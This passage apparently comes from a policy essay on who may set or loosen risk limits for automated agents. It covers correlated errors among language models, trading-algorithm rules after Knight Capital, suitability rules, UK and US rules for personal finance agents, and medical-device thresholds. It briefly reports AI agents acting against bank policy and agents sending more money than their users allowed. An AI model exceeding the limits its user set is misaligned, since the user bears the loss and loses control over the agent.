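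Thoma thinks it doesn't help with the design to say, as people often do, that designers and users share responsibility for what an agent does. Designers and users could negotiate a setting, but they would first have to agree on whether they were negotiating about one rescue or a hundred. Sharing the blame afterwards is also awkward. If cautious cars cause 100 extra deaths, the designer can reply that each car did what its owner would reasonably have done. If a risk-neutral rescue centre saves nobody when it could have saved someone for certain, the local coordinator can reply that the policy made sense only to the people who wrote it. A contract or law that divides liability between them should therefore also specify who chose the setting and which cases they had in mind.

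Buchak's Risk Principle puts first the risk attitude of the person in danger, who is not one of Thoma's two candidates. For rescues, considering that person's attitude supports Thoma's conclusion. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the four victims has a 25% chance of surviving under the safe policy and a 37.5% chance under the risky one. Her only possible outcomes are living and dying, so she would not prefer the lower chance however risk-averse she was.

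Losses of money are different because they come in many sizes. At the 80% threshold in the earlier test, wrongful freezes cost each customer $1.35 on average. Suppose the payment company could avoid those freezes by delaying everyone's payments slightly, at a cost of $2 per customer. For a million customers, the freezes would cost $1.35 million and the delays $2 million, and the company can predict both totals closely. But the most cautious reasonable customer would pay up to $3.34 to avoid the risk of a freeze, so she would prefer the delay. The predictability of the company's total doesn't reduce her own risk. Unless the company compensates customers for wrongful freezes, it can't justify risk neutrality by the size of its customer base alone.

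### When the cases aren't independent

Thoma stipulates that the outcomes are independent. That is doubtful for software, because every copy of an agent may carry the same mistake. If *r* is the average correlation between the outcomes of any two cases, the variance of the number of successes in *n* cases is

*n* × *p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 100 rescues, *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.1, the variance rises from 25 to 272.5, and the standard deviation from 5 to about 16.5. The table shows how often the risky policy would save fewer people than the safe one. The three middle rows use a normal approximation, which becomes less accurate as *r* rises.

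| Correlation *r* | Standard deviation of successes | Chance that the risky policy does worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.04% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 17 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 28 | 28% |
| 1 | 50 | 50% |

More rescues would barely help. At *r* = 0.1, even a million of them would leave a chance of about 15%, because the shared part of the error doesn't average out. The changing-lanes case is even more sensitive to correlation. A correlation of just 0.001 between its 100,000 outcomes would raise the standard deviation from 20 deaths to about 200, as large as the expected number of deaths.

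Correlation doesn't change the averages, so a risk-neutral chooser would still pick the risky policy. But Thoma's argument was also meant to persuade cautious choosers, and for them it relied on the better total being almost certain. Without that near-certainty, the high-level chooser has to decide how much risk to take with the total.

Outcomes can be correlated even when the accidents are unrelated, if the agent's estimate is wrong in the same way each time. Suppose the centre believes its chance of success is 50%, but the true rate could easily be 16 percentage points higher or lower. That uncertainty alone produces a correlation of 0.1. The account-freezing agent made this kind of error when it put the chance of fraud at 80% or more for accounts of which only about 5% were fraudulent. Doubling the number of accounts would have doubled the damage rather than averaging out the error.

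A shared trigger can do the same. On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic signals in San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) explains that a car occasionally asks for a confirmation check first. For one car on an ordinary day, asking is sensible and takes little effort. During the blackout, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025), the company received more requests than it could handle. Cars stalled and blocked traffic, although the fleet successfully crossed 7,000 dark signals. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of robotaxis freezing during an earthquake, flood or fire. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) announced a fleet-wide update to help the cars cross such junctions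 "more decisively".

The blackout also shows that each error can cost more when many happen at once. If the payment company's staff can review 500 frozen accounts a day, 15,000 wrongful freezes spread over a year are manageable. If a faulty update causes all 15,000 in one afternoon, the last customer waits 30 days and will lose far more than $90.

### How often language models err together

No recent study directly measures the *r* in the formula, the correlation between different cases that one fleet handles. The closest evidence comes from running the same agent repeatedly on the same task. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) did this 64 times per question on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. They calculated the share of variation in results that came from differences between questions. This share also measures how strongly two runs on the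 same question correlate. Across GAIA's three difficulty levels, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.66 for GPT-4o and from 0.63 to 0.77 for the newer GPT-5, so copies of the better model were more likely to succeed or fail together. These figures would apply to a fleet whose members all meet the same situation, such as a new scam that reaches thousands of accounts in a week. The correlation between unrelated cases should be much lower.

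Randomness in an agent's behaviour reduces the correlation. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents four scientific tasks and varied their instructions, time limits and underlying models. About 54% of the variation in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. Copies of an agent can therefore handle the same task very differently, so an auditor shouldn't assume that *r* is close to 1.

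A deployer might hope to lower the correlation by using models from several developers. The evidence suggests that this helps less than one would expect:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.
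- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones.
- Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they judged which of two answers was better. For ten judges built from five small open-weight models, it was 0.21.
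- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher error correlation, 0.77, among three older models that forecast whether various events would happen. This probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro calculates each error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast, and the outcome is the same for every model, so two models that always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any real mistake.

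All of these studies give different models the same question, so their correlations can't be used directly in the formula for 100 different rescues. But the studies do show that a second model is a weak check on the first. Mixing stronger and weaker models provides a better check. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the panel's value from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But three of the frontier judges alone were slightly more accurate than the whole mixed panel, so a deployer may have to give up some accuracy for more independence.

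Shared behaviour isn't always harmful. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which language models traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. As the models' share of the market grew, prices followed the asset's true value more closely. The researchers then told every model, falsely, that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline. A risk committee should therefore look for whatever all its agents rely on, such as a single data feed or a single supplier's fraud score, and test what happens when it is wrong.

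Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, make a similar argument mathematically. In their model, agents built on one foundation model share a risk that adding more agents can't reduce. Monitoring can't remove it either, so Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any single model in advance. Their figures are illustrative and don't show how large the shared risk is in practice. The payment company already needs a small initial release to test a new threshold, and this would also keep a faulty update from reaching everyone on the same day.

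### A better total can fall on the same people

A better total can also hide who bears the risk. Thoma describes an unpleasant task that one of two people must do, when neither deserves it more. Choosing one outright and tossing a coin have the same expected value, but the coin seems fairer because it gives both a chance of avoiding the task. She sets this problem aside to concentrate on risk aversion, but a high-level chooser can't ignore it, because a fixed policy makes the same choice every time.

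In the rescue case, the risk-neutral policy never sends the team to the person who is alone. If lone victims are mostly people who live on remote roads, the same community goes without rescue every time. The centre could instead use a lottery that sends the team to the larger accident two-thirds of the time, which would give each of the four victims a one-in-three chance of surviving. Over 100 rescues, the lottery would save 133 people on average, about 17 fewer than the 150 saved under the risk-neutral policy. Someone who rejects the lottery because it saves fewer people could still favour stationing a second team near the remote roads.

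When firms share a model, the same person can be rejected repeatedly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model, the figure would be 75%, since they would all pick the same people. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been poor candidates. Sharing a model also had a benefit in a simulation where each firm could hire only one person. The applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, because those the model favoured had more offers to choose from.

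The same could happen to the nurse if she keeps accounts with three payment companies as a precaution. If each company wrongly freezes 1.5% of innocent accounts and their errors are independent, the chance that she loses access to all three is about 1 in 300,000. If all three buy the same fraud model and it reacts to the transfer from her sister, the chance could be as high as 1 in 67. Each company would wrongly freeze the same number of accounts in both situations, so a regulator could see the difference only by comparing the companies' records and counting how many people had every account frozen.

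## Legal minimums for agents in finance

Financial regulators have had time to work out who may loosen an automated system's limits, because computers were trading on stock exchanges long before chatbots could spend money. When a mistake could hurt other people in the market, the rules usually don't let the client who would profit from looser limits control them. The client has more say when only the client stands to lose, although some rules still prevent clients from taking too much risk. The rules for AI agents that handle a consumer's money are newer and leave much more undecided.

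### Why a trader's broker controls the limits

An investor who wants to trade on a US stock exchange normally goes through a broker, and if the investor can't pay for a trade, the broker usually has to. Before 2010, some brokers let fast-trading clients send orders to the exchange under the broker's name without checking them first. Checks took time, so clients who competed on speed preferred brokers that skipped them. If only one broker introduced checks, it could lose those clients to its rivals, so the brokers were in the same kind of race as the two payment companies that fraudsters chose between.

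The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended the practice with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, adopted in November 2010. Brokers must now check every order before it reaches the exchange. They must reject orders that would take the client or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they repeat earlier ones. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks, so a client can ask for a higher limit but can't change the limit itself. The one exception lets a broker hand certain regulatory checks, but not the financial limits, to a client that is itself a registered broker and knows the end customer better.

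The SEC lets the broker set the numerical limits, but they have to be "appropriate". The broker also has to review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive has to certify them. In effect, the rule replaces the client's risk tolerance with the broker's. That is sensible, because the broker knows the client's finances better than a regulator does and may lose money if the client's algorithm malfunctions.

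But the broker's own losses are only part of the harm. Suppose a client has deposited $5 million with its broker, and a faulty algorithm loses the client $5 million and costs other traders $20 million. The broker loses nothing, so if it considered only its own exposure, it would set the limit too high. The checks on price and size prevent some of this harm because they apply even when the client can easily afford the mistake.

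### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-known test of the market access rule came on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Knight had updated its router, the software that splits a customer's order into small orders and sends them to the market. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. That function kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the function.

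A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, incoming orders turned on the old function on that server, and the function could not detect when it should stop.

According to the SEC's October 2013 order against Knight, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares, in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started the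 old function on those servers too.

The market access rule was already in force, and the right party, Knight, controlled the limits. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the stray trades but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order, so its unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule.

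The average trade was only about 100 shares, so a limit on order size would have let nearly all the orders through. Knight needed a limit on the running total. The equivalent for the payment company would be a cap on freezes per hour, since each wrongful freeze may look reasonable by itself.

Knight also bore most of the loss itself. In 75 of the stocks, it made more than a fifth of all trades and helped move the price by more than 5%. This gave some other investors better prices and others worse ones, so part of the effect was a transfer between them. Knight therefore had a very strong financial reason to prevent the failure, but it still happened. An auditor should ask who chose a limit, and also check that the limit can stop the agent by sending test orders that it ought to block.

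### The EU's standards for trading algorithms

The EU's algorithmic trading standards, Regulation 2017/589, have applied since January 2018 and describe the controls in more detail. A firm that trades by algorithm must limit the price, value and volume of its orders and the number of messages it sends. Its system must also shut itself off after a preset number of repeated trades by the same strategy, and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. A working shutoff like this would probably have stopped Knight's router early.

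The standards also require a kill function, which lets staff cancel all the firm's unfilled orders at once. Alerts must reach staff within five seconds of the triggering event. Each year the firm must assess its own systems. Its risk managers write a report, which internal auditors check and senior managers approve.

A kill function doesn't undo trades that have already gone through. If Knight's losses had built up evenly, stopping the router after ten minutes would still have left the firm with a loss of about $100 million. Stopping can also do harm. If a firm has bought shares and is halfway through a second trade to protect itself against a fall in their price, cancelling the rest of that trade would leave it exposed.

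When a firm gives its clients direct access to an exchange, the EU standards, like the US rule, allow only the firm to set or change the limits on those clients' orders. A firm that trades with its own money, however, sets its own limits, and under the standards it should consider its risk tolerance, among other factors. The company that profits from an aggressive setting can therefore choose it, subject to the required controls and separate checks by the exchange.

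The EU standards let a firm override its own checks to send a blocked order, but only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk managers must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it, so the trader who wants the order can't approve the exception alone.

### Clients who want more risk than they can afford

Suitability rules apply when a firm gives investment advice or manages a client's portfolio. Under EU law, the firm must find out how much risk the client is willing to take and whether the client could afford the loss. Regulators call the second test capacity for loss.

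Suppose a client has £50,000 and needs £40,000 of it next year to buy a house. She says she wouldn't mind a 40% fall in the value of her investments, but a fall of more than 20% would leave her unable to buy the house. Her capacity for loss is therefore 20%, and an adviser shouldn't recommend a portfolio that could easily fall by 40%, however confident she sounds. A high capacity for loss doesn't justify more risk than a client wants, so the adviser still has to respect the caution of a rich client who can afford large losses but dislikes risk.

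Under Buchak's principle, an adviser would follow a client's known attitude to risk. Suitability rules let the adviser do so only while the client can afford the possible losses, so they protect her future self from a choice she would make today. Under EU law, a firm that advises through an automated system is as responsible for suitability as one that employs human advisers, so it can't excuse an unsuitable recommendation by saying that the client chose the risk setting.

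These protections are much weaker for people who invest without advice. A buyer of ordinary shares gets no suitability test, and for more complex products the firm often only has to check the buyer's knowledge and give a warning. If a personal AI agent picks an investment and sends the order in its user's name, the broker may see only a customer making her own decision. Nobody will then have assessed her capacity for loss, unless the company behind the agent is regulated as an adviser.

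For some products, regulators don't rely on advisers at all. A contract for difference is a bet on the price of something the client doesn't own, usually made with borrowed exposure, or leverage. In 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) capped the leverage that firms could offer retail clients, after national regulators found that between 74% and 89% of retail accounts lost money. National regulators later made similar caps permanent. The caps are lower for assets whose prices move more:

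| Asset | Maximum leverage | Price move that wipes out the client's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Major currencies | 30 to 1 | 3.3% |
| Gold and major share indices | 20 to 1 | 5% |
| Other commodities | 10 to 1 | 10% |
| Individual shares | 5 to 1 | 20% |
| Cryptocurrencies | 2 to 1 | 50% |

With €1,000 and leverage of 30 to 1, a client can bet on €30,000 of currency. The firm has to start closing the client's bets when the money backing them falls to half the required amount, which in this case happens after the currency moves about 1.7% against the client. The client can't lose more than the money in the account. The firm bears any loss beyond that, so it has its own reason to close losing bets quickly.

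An agent that trades for a retail client can't exceed the cap, whatever the client tells it. The cap stops applying only if the client qualifies as a professional, which depends on matters such as trading experience and portfolio size. On Mill's view of liberty, the cap is harder to defend than the market access rule, because the client is mostly risking their own money. Defenders of the cap usually argue that so many clients lose money that few of them can have understood the bet.

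### Savers who make no choice

Many US employers automatically enrol their workers in a pension plan. Some workers never say how they want the money invested, so someone else has to choose a level of risk for them. Under a 2007 US Department of Labor regulation, a plan's managers aren't liable for these workers' investment losses if they put the money in a "qualified default investment alternative" and meet certain conditions. They remain responsible for choosing the fund carefully and monitoring it.

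The regulation allows three main kinds of long-term default: a fund or portfolio that becomes more cautious as the saver nears retirement, a balanced fund whose risk suits the plan's members as a whole, and a professionally managed account. None of them has to reflect an individual saver's attitude to risk. Savers must receive notice before the first investment and every year afterwards, and they can move their money elsewhere at least once every three months.

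A fund that aims only to preserve the saver's money generally qualifies for no more than the first 120 days. Keeping a young worker's pension in something like cash for 40 years would probably leave her much poorer in retirement, even though it would look cautious. For example, $10,000 grows to about $18,000 in 30 years at 2% a year, and to about $43,000 at 5%. Higher returns aren't guaranteed, but the regulation treats missing out on them as a harm in itself. Clatterbuck and colleagues criticised Buchak's principle for overlooking this kind of loss.

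The regulation's protection from liability matters as much as its list of funds, because it lets a manager take a reasonable risk on the saver's behalf without having to pay if markets fall. Without it, a manager who feared lawsuits might choose the safest-looking fund, since savers notice a crash more readily than decades of slow growth.

### Personal agents under UK rules

Regulators are now asking similar questions about AI agents that manage consumers' money. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority asked Sheldon Mills to review the long-term effects of AI on consumer finance. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) describes five roles for the human, from operating AI as a tool to observing while it acts. An "approver" authorises each action the AI has prepared, while an "observer" monitors results as the AI acts continuously within agreed limits.

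The FCA gives consumers much the same choice. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA's consumer guidance describes several ways to give an agent authority, including approving each transaction and setting limits in advance. Either way, the customer chooses the limit, which is reasonable when the money is hers. But the choice helps only if something enforces the limit and she can withdraw her permission whenever she wants.

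The FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November, shortly after a joint statement with other UK regulators on personal agents. Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA expects firms to work out how to tell when they are dealing with a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities accepting them would create. A bank can therefore refuse a payment even if the agent was acting within the customer's limits.

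Albu reports that a firm that runs its own agent remains responsible for it, as do its senior managers, whether they built the system or bought it. They have to understand how much autonomy it has and which controls would work under stress, according to Albu. Under the Consumer Duty, which has applied since 2023, they must avoid causing foreseeable harm to their retail customers. The duty protects the nurse from the payment company, but it generally doesn't protect the pensioner, who isn't the company's customer.

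None of these legal minimums sets a numerical risk tolerance. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the FCA's long-standing position that it won't write rules specifically for AI, and the trouble firms have had in applying the existing ones. The FCA responded on 19 October with *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice covering the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports that the regulator wants agents to have clear limits to protect consumers. Firms and their customers still decide what those limits should be.

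Many of the agents people use may fall outside these rules. Mills found that about 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, but few realise they would have no formal route to compensation. Some of these tools may need authorisation as they gain new abilities. According to Albu, the FCA's main concern is agents that start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, and a company can't avoid regulation by calling itself a technology provider.

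### US banks and the agent's mistakes

Large US banks have been stricter. Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents that try to log in with a customer's banking credentials. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called these agents too risky for clients and the bank. JPMorgan still lets customers share their data through approved providers.

Under Wells Fargo's new online access agreement, from 24 November 2026 the bank may treat requests from a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, and it may also block such tools (*We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*). Colliander's *Bankerna* (2026) adds that the bank accepts no duty to check what the agent is authorised to do. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that the customer is liable even when the agent misreads an instruction or exceeds its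 limits, unless a consumer protection law provides otherwise.

A Wells Fargo customer can give her agent a $100 limit, but the bank doesn't promise to enforce it. If the agent sends $900, she may have to bear the loss and try to recover it from the agent's developer. The FCA, by contrast, expects firms to find out what an agent is allowed to do. The German bank Scalable Capital used a safer arrangement when it opened its investment platform to outside AI assistants. Hong reports that users had to approve each trade and the assistants couldn't make payments or withdraw money, so an assistant that ignored its user's instructions still couldn't have emptied the account.

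Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, limits what US consumers can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers, whatever their bank's terms say. A consumer who reports a stolen bank card within two business days of discovering the theft generally loses no more than $50. But a transfer by someone she gave access to doesn't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank that this person is no longer allowed to make transfers. Until then, under the regulation's official commentary, she is fully liable even if that person exceeds the authority she gave them.

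Congress and regulators wrote these rules with people such as relatives and co-workers in mind. Colliander notes that no court or regulator has decided whether an AI agent counts as someone to whom the customer gave access. If it does, the likely results are:

| What happens | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen card, and the customer reports it within two business days | The bank, apart from up to $50 |
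| The customer gives her agent a $100 limit and it sends $900 | The customer |
| She tells the bank that the agent has lost its authority, and it then sends $900 | The bank |
| A criminal steals her login from the agent's developer and sends $900 | Mostly the bank, if she reports it in time |

The last row is likely to cause disputes. Colliander reports that under Citi's new terms, customers bear the loss even if the AI tool leaks their login details or is hacked. But a customer who gives an agent access isn't obviously giving access to a criminal who attacks the agent's developer, and US law doesn't let a bank remove a consumer's statutory protection by contract.

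Wells Fargo also wants customers to keep proof that they have withdrawn an agent's permission. A spokesperson told American Banker that customers can withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. This is a fair point, and telling the agent to stop isn't enough under Regulation E either, because the bank has to know. But a customer can notify the bank by telephone, and in a lawsuit the bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised. A button in the bank's app for withdrawing an agent's access would give both sides a record.

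The banks have good reasons for caution. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that banks had found agents accessing accounts, or even attempting transactions, against bank policy. An agent with a customer's login can also do almost anything the customer can. Bill Demchak, chief executive of the bank PNC, argues that AI developers should bear responsibility when transactions go wrong, according to The Korea Daily.

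The banks have a commercial motive too. Colliander points out that agents that look for the best interest rate could make cheap deposits more expensive for banks. If a million of a bank's customers each moved $20,000 to an account elsewhere that paid three percentage points more, together they would earn an extra $600 million a year, and the bank would have to replace the deposits or raise its rates to keep them. Citi's new terms don't apply to its own AI agents. A regulator judging these restrictions should ask whether a bank holds its own agents to the same safety standard as other companies' agents.

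### Who can loosen each limit

The rules give the power to loosen a limit to different people, depending largely on who would be hurt.

| Rule | Who stands to lose | Who sets the limit | How a client can loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Other traders and the broker | The broker | Only by persuading the broker |
| EU algorithmic trading standards | Other traders | The trading firm, including for clients with direct access | Only by persuading the firm |
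| Suitability rules | The client | The adviser, after questioning the client | By investing without advice |
| Leverage caps | The client | The regulator | By qualifying as a professional |
| US pension default | The saver | The plan's managers, from a regulator's list | By choosing another investment |
| FCA guidance on personal agents | The customer | The customer, within what the firm accepts | By changing the agent's permissions |

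No client can loosen a limit alone when other people could lose out, but clients who risk their own money can usually opt out of a limit, though perhaps only in narrow circumstances. For the payment company, this pattern suggests that an employee whose bonus depends on fraud losses shouldn't be able to lower the threshold alone. The pattern doesn't settle whether the company should have the final say, because under the EU standards a firm that trades for itself also sets its own limits.

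None of the parties listed in the table asks the other traders how much risk they would accept. Regulators act for them, mostly through general terms such as "appropriate". This works fairly well in markets, where big trading firms can study the rules and lobby for better ones. A pensioner who has never heard of the payment company can't do that, so a regulator would have to deliberately look for her losses.

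Protecting a client is also harder to separate from protecting everyone else when many people use similar agents. One customer who tells her agent to chase the best savings rate risks only her own money. But suppose a bank has a million customers with $5,000 each, and a fifth of them use agents that react to the same news. The bank could lose $1 billion of deposits in a day, and the customers without agents would be exposed too. Mills warns that agents could move money continuously and that shared models could make firms and consumers act alike. A limit that each customer could otherwise safely set for herself could then need a legal minimum, such as a short delay before an agent moves a large balance.

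### The cost of too much caution

Mills counts £300 billion in low-interest accounts in the UK. Each extra percentage point of interest would earn savers £3 billion a year. A rule that made agents too cautious to move the money, or let banks block them, would cost savers some of that gain without causing any event that a regulator would investigate. The US pension regulation guards against excess caution by not treating a cash-like fund as a safe long-term choice. Regulators of personal agents could similarly require a bank that blocks outside agents to offer a safe way to connect them, with limits that the bank enforces.

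UK law gives payment companies reasons both to freeze accounts and not to. Since October 2024, firms have generally had to reimburse consumers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost. The rule protects the pensioner even though she isn't the payment company's customer.

Requiring a receiving firm to repay fraud victims also changes its threshold for freezing accounts. A firm that never repaid them would have no direct financial reason to freeze a fraudster's account. If it has to pay half of a $400 loss, its threshold becomes 10/(200 + 10), or about 4.8%, far below the 20% that minimises total losses. A rule that corrects one externality can therefore make a company more aggressive toward people whose losses it still doesn't count, in this case its innocent customers.

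Another UK rule from the same month limits how firms may delay outgoing payments. A firm with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud can hold a payment for up to four business days while it investigates, but it must tell the customer and cover any interest or charges the delay causes. The rule applies to individual payments, while the power to freeze a whole account comes mainly from the firm's contract with the customer and from money-laundering law.

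The law also sets no percentage for "reasonable grounds to suspect". In money-laundering cases, English courts have described suspicion as thinking there is a possibility that is more than fanciful, and a 5% chance of fraud might well qualify. The Consumer Duty is the main constraint in the other direction, because it requires the company to avoid foreseeable harm. Once the company has tested its 60% setting and found that 17 of 1,000 innocent customers would miss rent or another essential payment, it will struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

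## Legal minimums in medicine and on the road

Patients rarely choose how much risk a medical device takes, though they are the ones harmed when it takes too much or too little. In the United States, the choice may belong to the device's maker and a regulator, to the patient within approved limits, to the hospital, or to a company working under a state's special permission. On the road, a bad setting can kill someone the car's owner has never met, and the law has only begun to establish who may choose it.

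### A threshold the clinic can't move

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that looks for this damage in photographs of the eye. According to Retinal Physician, no clinician has to interpret the images. If the images are good enough, the software gives one of two results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, or screen again in 12 months. The clinic has no setting for changing the threshold between these results.

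The evidence for that line comes from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which compared the system's results with gradings by a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin. According to Digital Diagnostics, the maker, the trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The researchers decided in advance that sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system refers, had to exceed 85%. Specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears, had to exceed 82.5%. The system reached 87.2% and 90.7%. Sensitivity passed only narrowly, with a 95% interval of about 82% to 91%. The Hospitalist gives slightly different figures from the time of approval, 87.4% and 89.5%.

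Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients and 200 of them have the disease. At the published rates, the system refers 174 of the 200 to a specialist and misses 26. It also refers about 74 healthy people. A clinic with a long waiting list might prefer fewer referrals, and a clinic that earns money from eye examinations might prefer more. If the software allowed it, either clinic could move the threshold without any patient noticing.

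The pass marks still depend on a judgement about how bad a missed case is compared with a wasted appointment. The maker and the FDA made that judgement before they saw the results, and anyone can now read the figures. The *agent-risk* proposal similarly recommends that deployers declare their definition of loss before testing.

A fixed threshold is only known to work with the equipment used in the trial. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, studied a version of the system altered for a cheaper handheld camera, whose pictures have less contrast and show less of the retina. They ran a new trial with 626 participants to measure its accuracy. Patients at clinics that couldn't afford the original camera had to wait for that work, which is a drawback of fixing everything in advance.

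### A range for the patient to choose from

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood glucose. An automated pump reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the dose. Too much insulin can cause confusion, seizures or death within hours, while too little damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years. The pump's glucose target therefore trades one risk against the other, and both kinds of harm fall mainly on the person wearing the pump.

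Medtronic's MiniMed 780G, which the FDA approved in 2023, offers glucose targets of 100, 110 and 120 milligrams per decilitre, plus a temporary target of 150 for exercise. Beta Bionics' iLet, which the FDA cleared the same year, offers 110, 120 and 130. The wearer usually picks a target with a doctor's advice, but neither the wearer nor the doctor can set either pump to 80.

There are good reasons to let the wearer choose within the range. She knows whether she can feel low blood sugar coming on, whether she lives alone and how much she fears a seizure in her sleep. Under Buchak's principle, the pump should also follow her attitude to risk, because that attitude is known and the risk is hers. The limits matter most when someone else chooses for the wearer, as parents do for a small child.

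Some people build their own insulin-dosing systems from open-source software and choose limits that no regulator has approved. The FDA warned against unauthorised systems in 2019, after one user needed treatment for an insulin overdose. It can regulate companies that sell devices much more effectively than patients who build their own, so an approved range may not stop a determined user from choosing limits outside it.

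An insulin pump can also endanger strangers, because a driver whose glucose drops may lose control of the car. British rules address this risk by restricting driving rather than the pump. Drivers who use insulin must check their glucose within two hours before setting off and every two hours on the way, and under official guidance they should not drive when it is below about 72 mg/dL. The wearer still chooses her own glucose target and is restricted only in when she may drive.

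### Changing a device after approval

A maker generally needs new FDA clearance or approval before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Moving the eye-screening threshold would almost certainly count as such a change. A wearer who switches her pump's target from 120 to 110 needs no permission, because the FDA reviewed both targets.

Software changes more often than hardware, and a new application for every update would be slow. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make and how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. It can then release any change that passes the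 plan's tests without another application. IDx-DR had an early version of this arrangement. Innolitics, which hosts a summary of a later FDA submission, notes that the maker supplied a protocol to reduce the risk of algorithm changes.

A plan can also cover changes that differ between sites. A maker could ask for permission to tune a warning system to each hospital's patients, provided that sensitivity never falls below a stated figure. The regulator would still have approved the lowest sensitivity any hospital could have.

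These rules depend on the maker knowing that its device has changed. They would be harder to apply to an agent built on another company's language model, because the developer may update the model without the device maker's knowledge. The maker would need notice from the developer, as the payment company does.

### Sepsis alerts and the hospital's threshold

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, built a model that repeatedly scores patients' risk of sepsis. Each hospital could choose the score that triggered an alert. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model without the kind of trial that IDx-DR had to pass.

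Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. The model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who didn't only 63% of the time. Random guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83% in its own documents.

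Epic recommended setting the alert somewhere between 5 and 8. At a score of 6, the results were:

| Result | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| The model raised an alert | 6,971 |
| The patient had sepsis and the model raised an alert | 843 |
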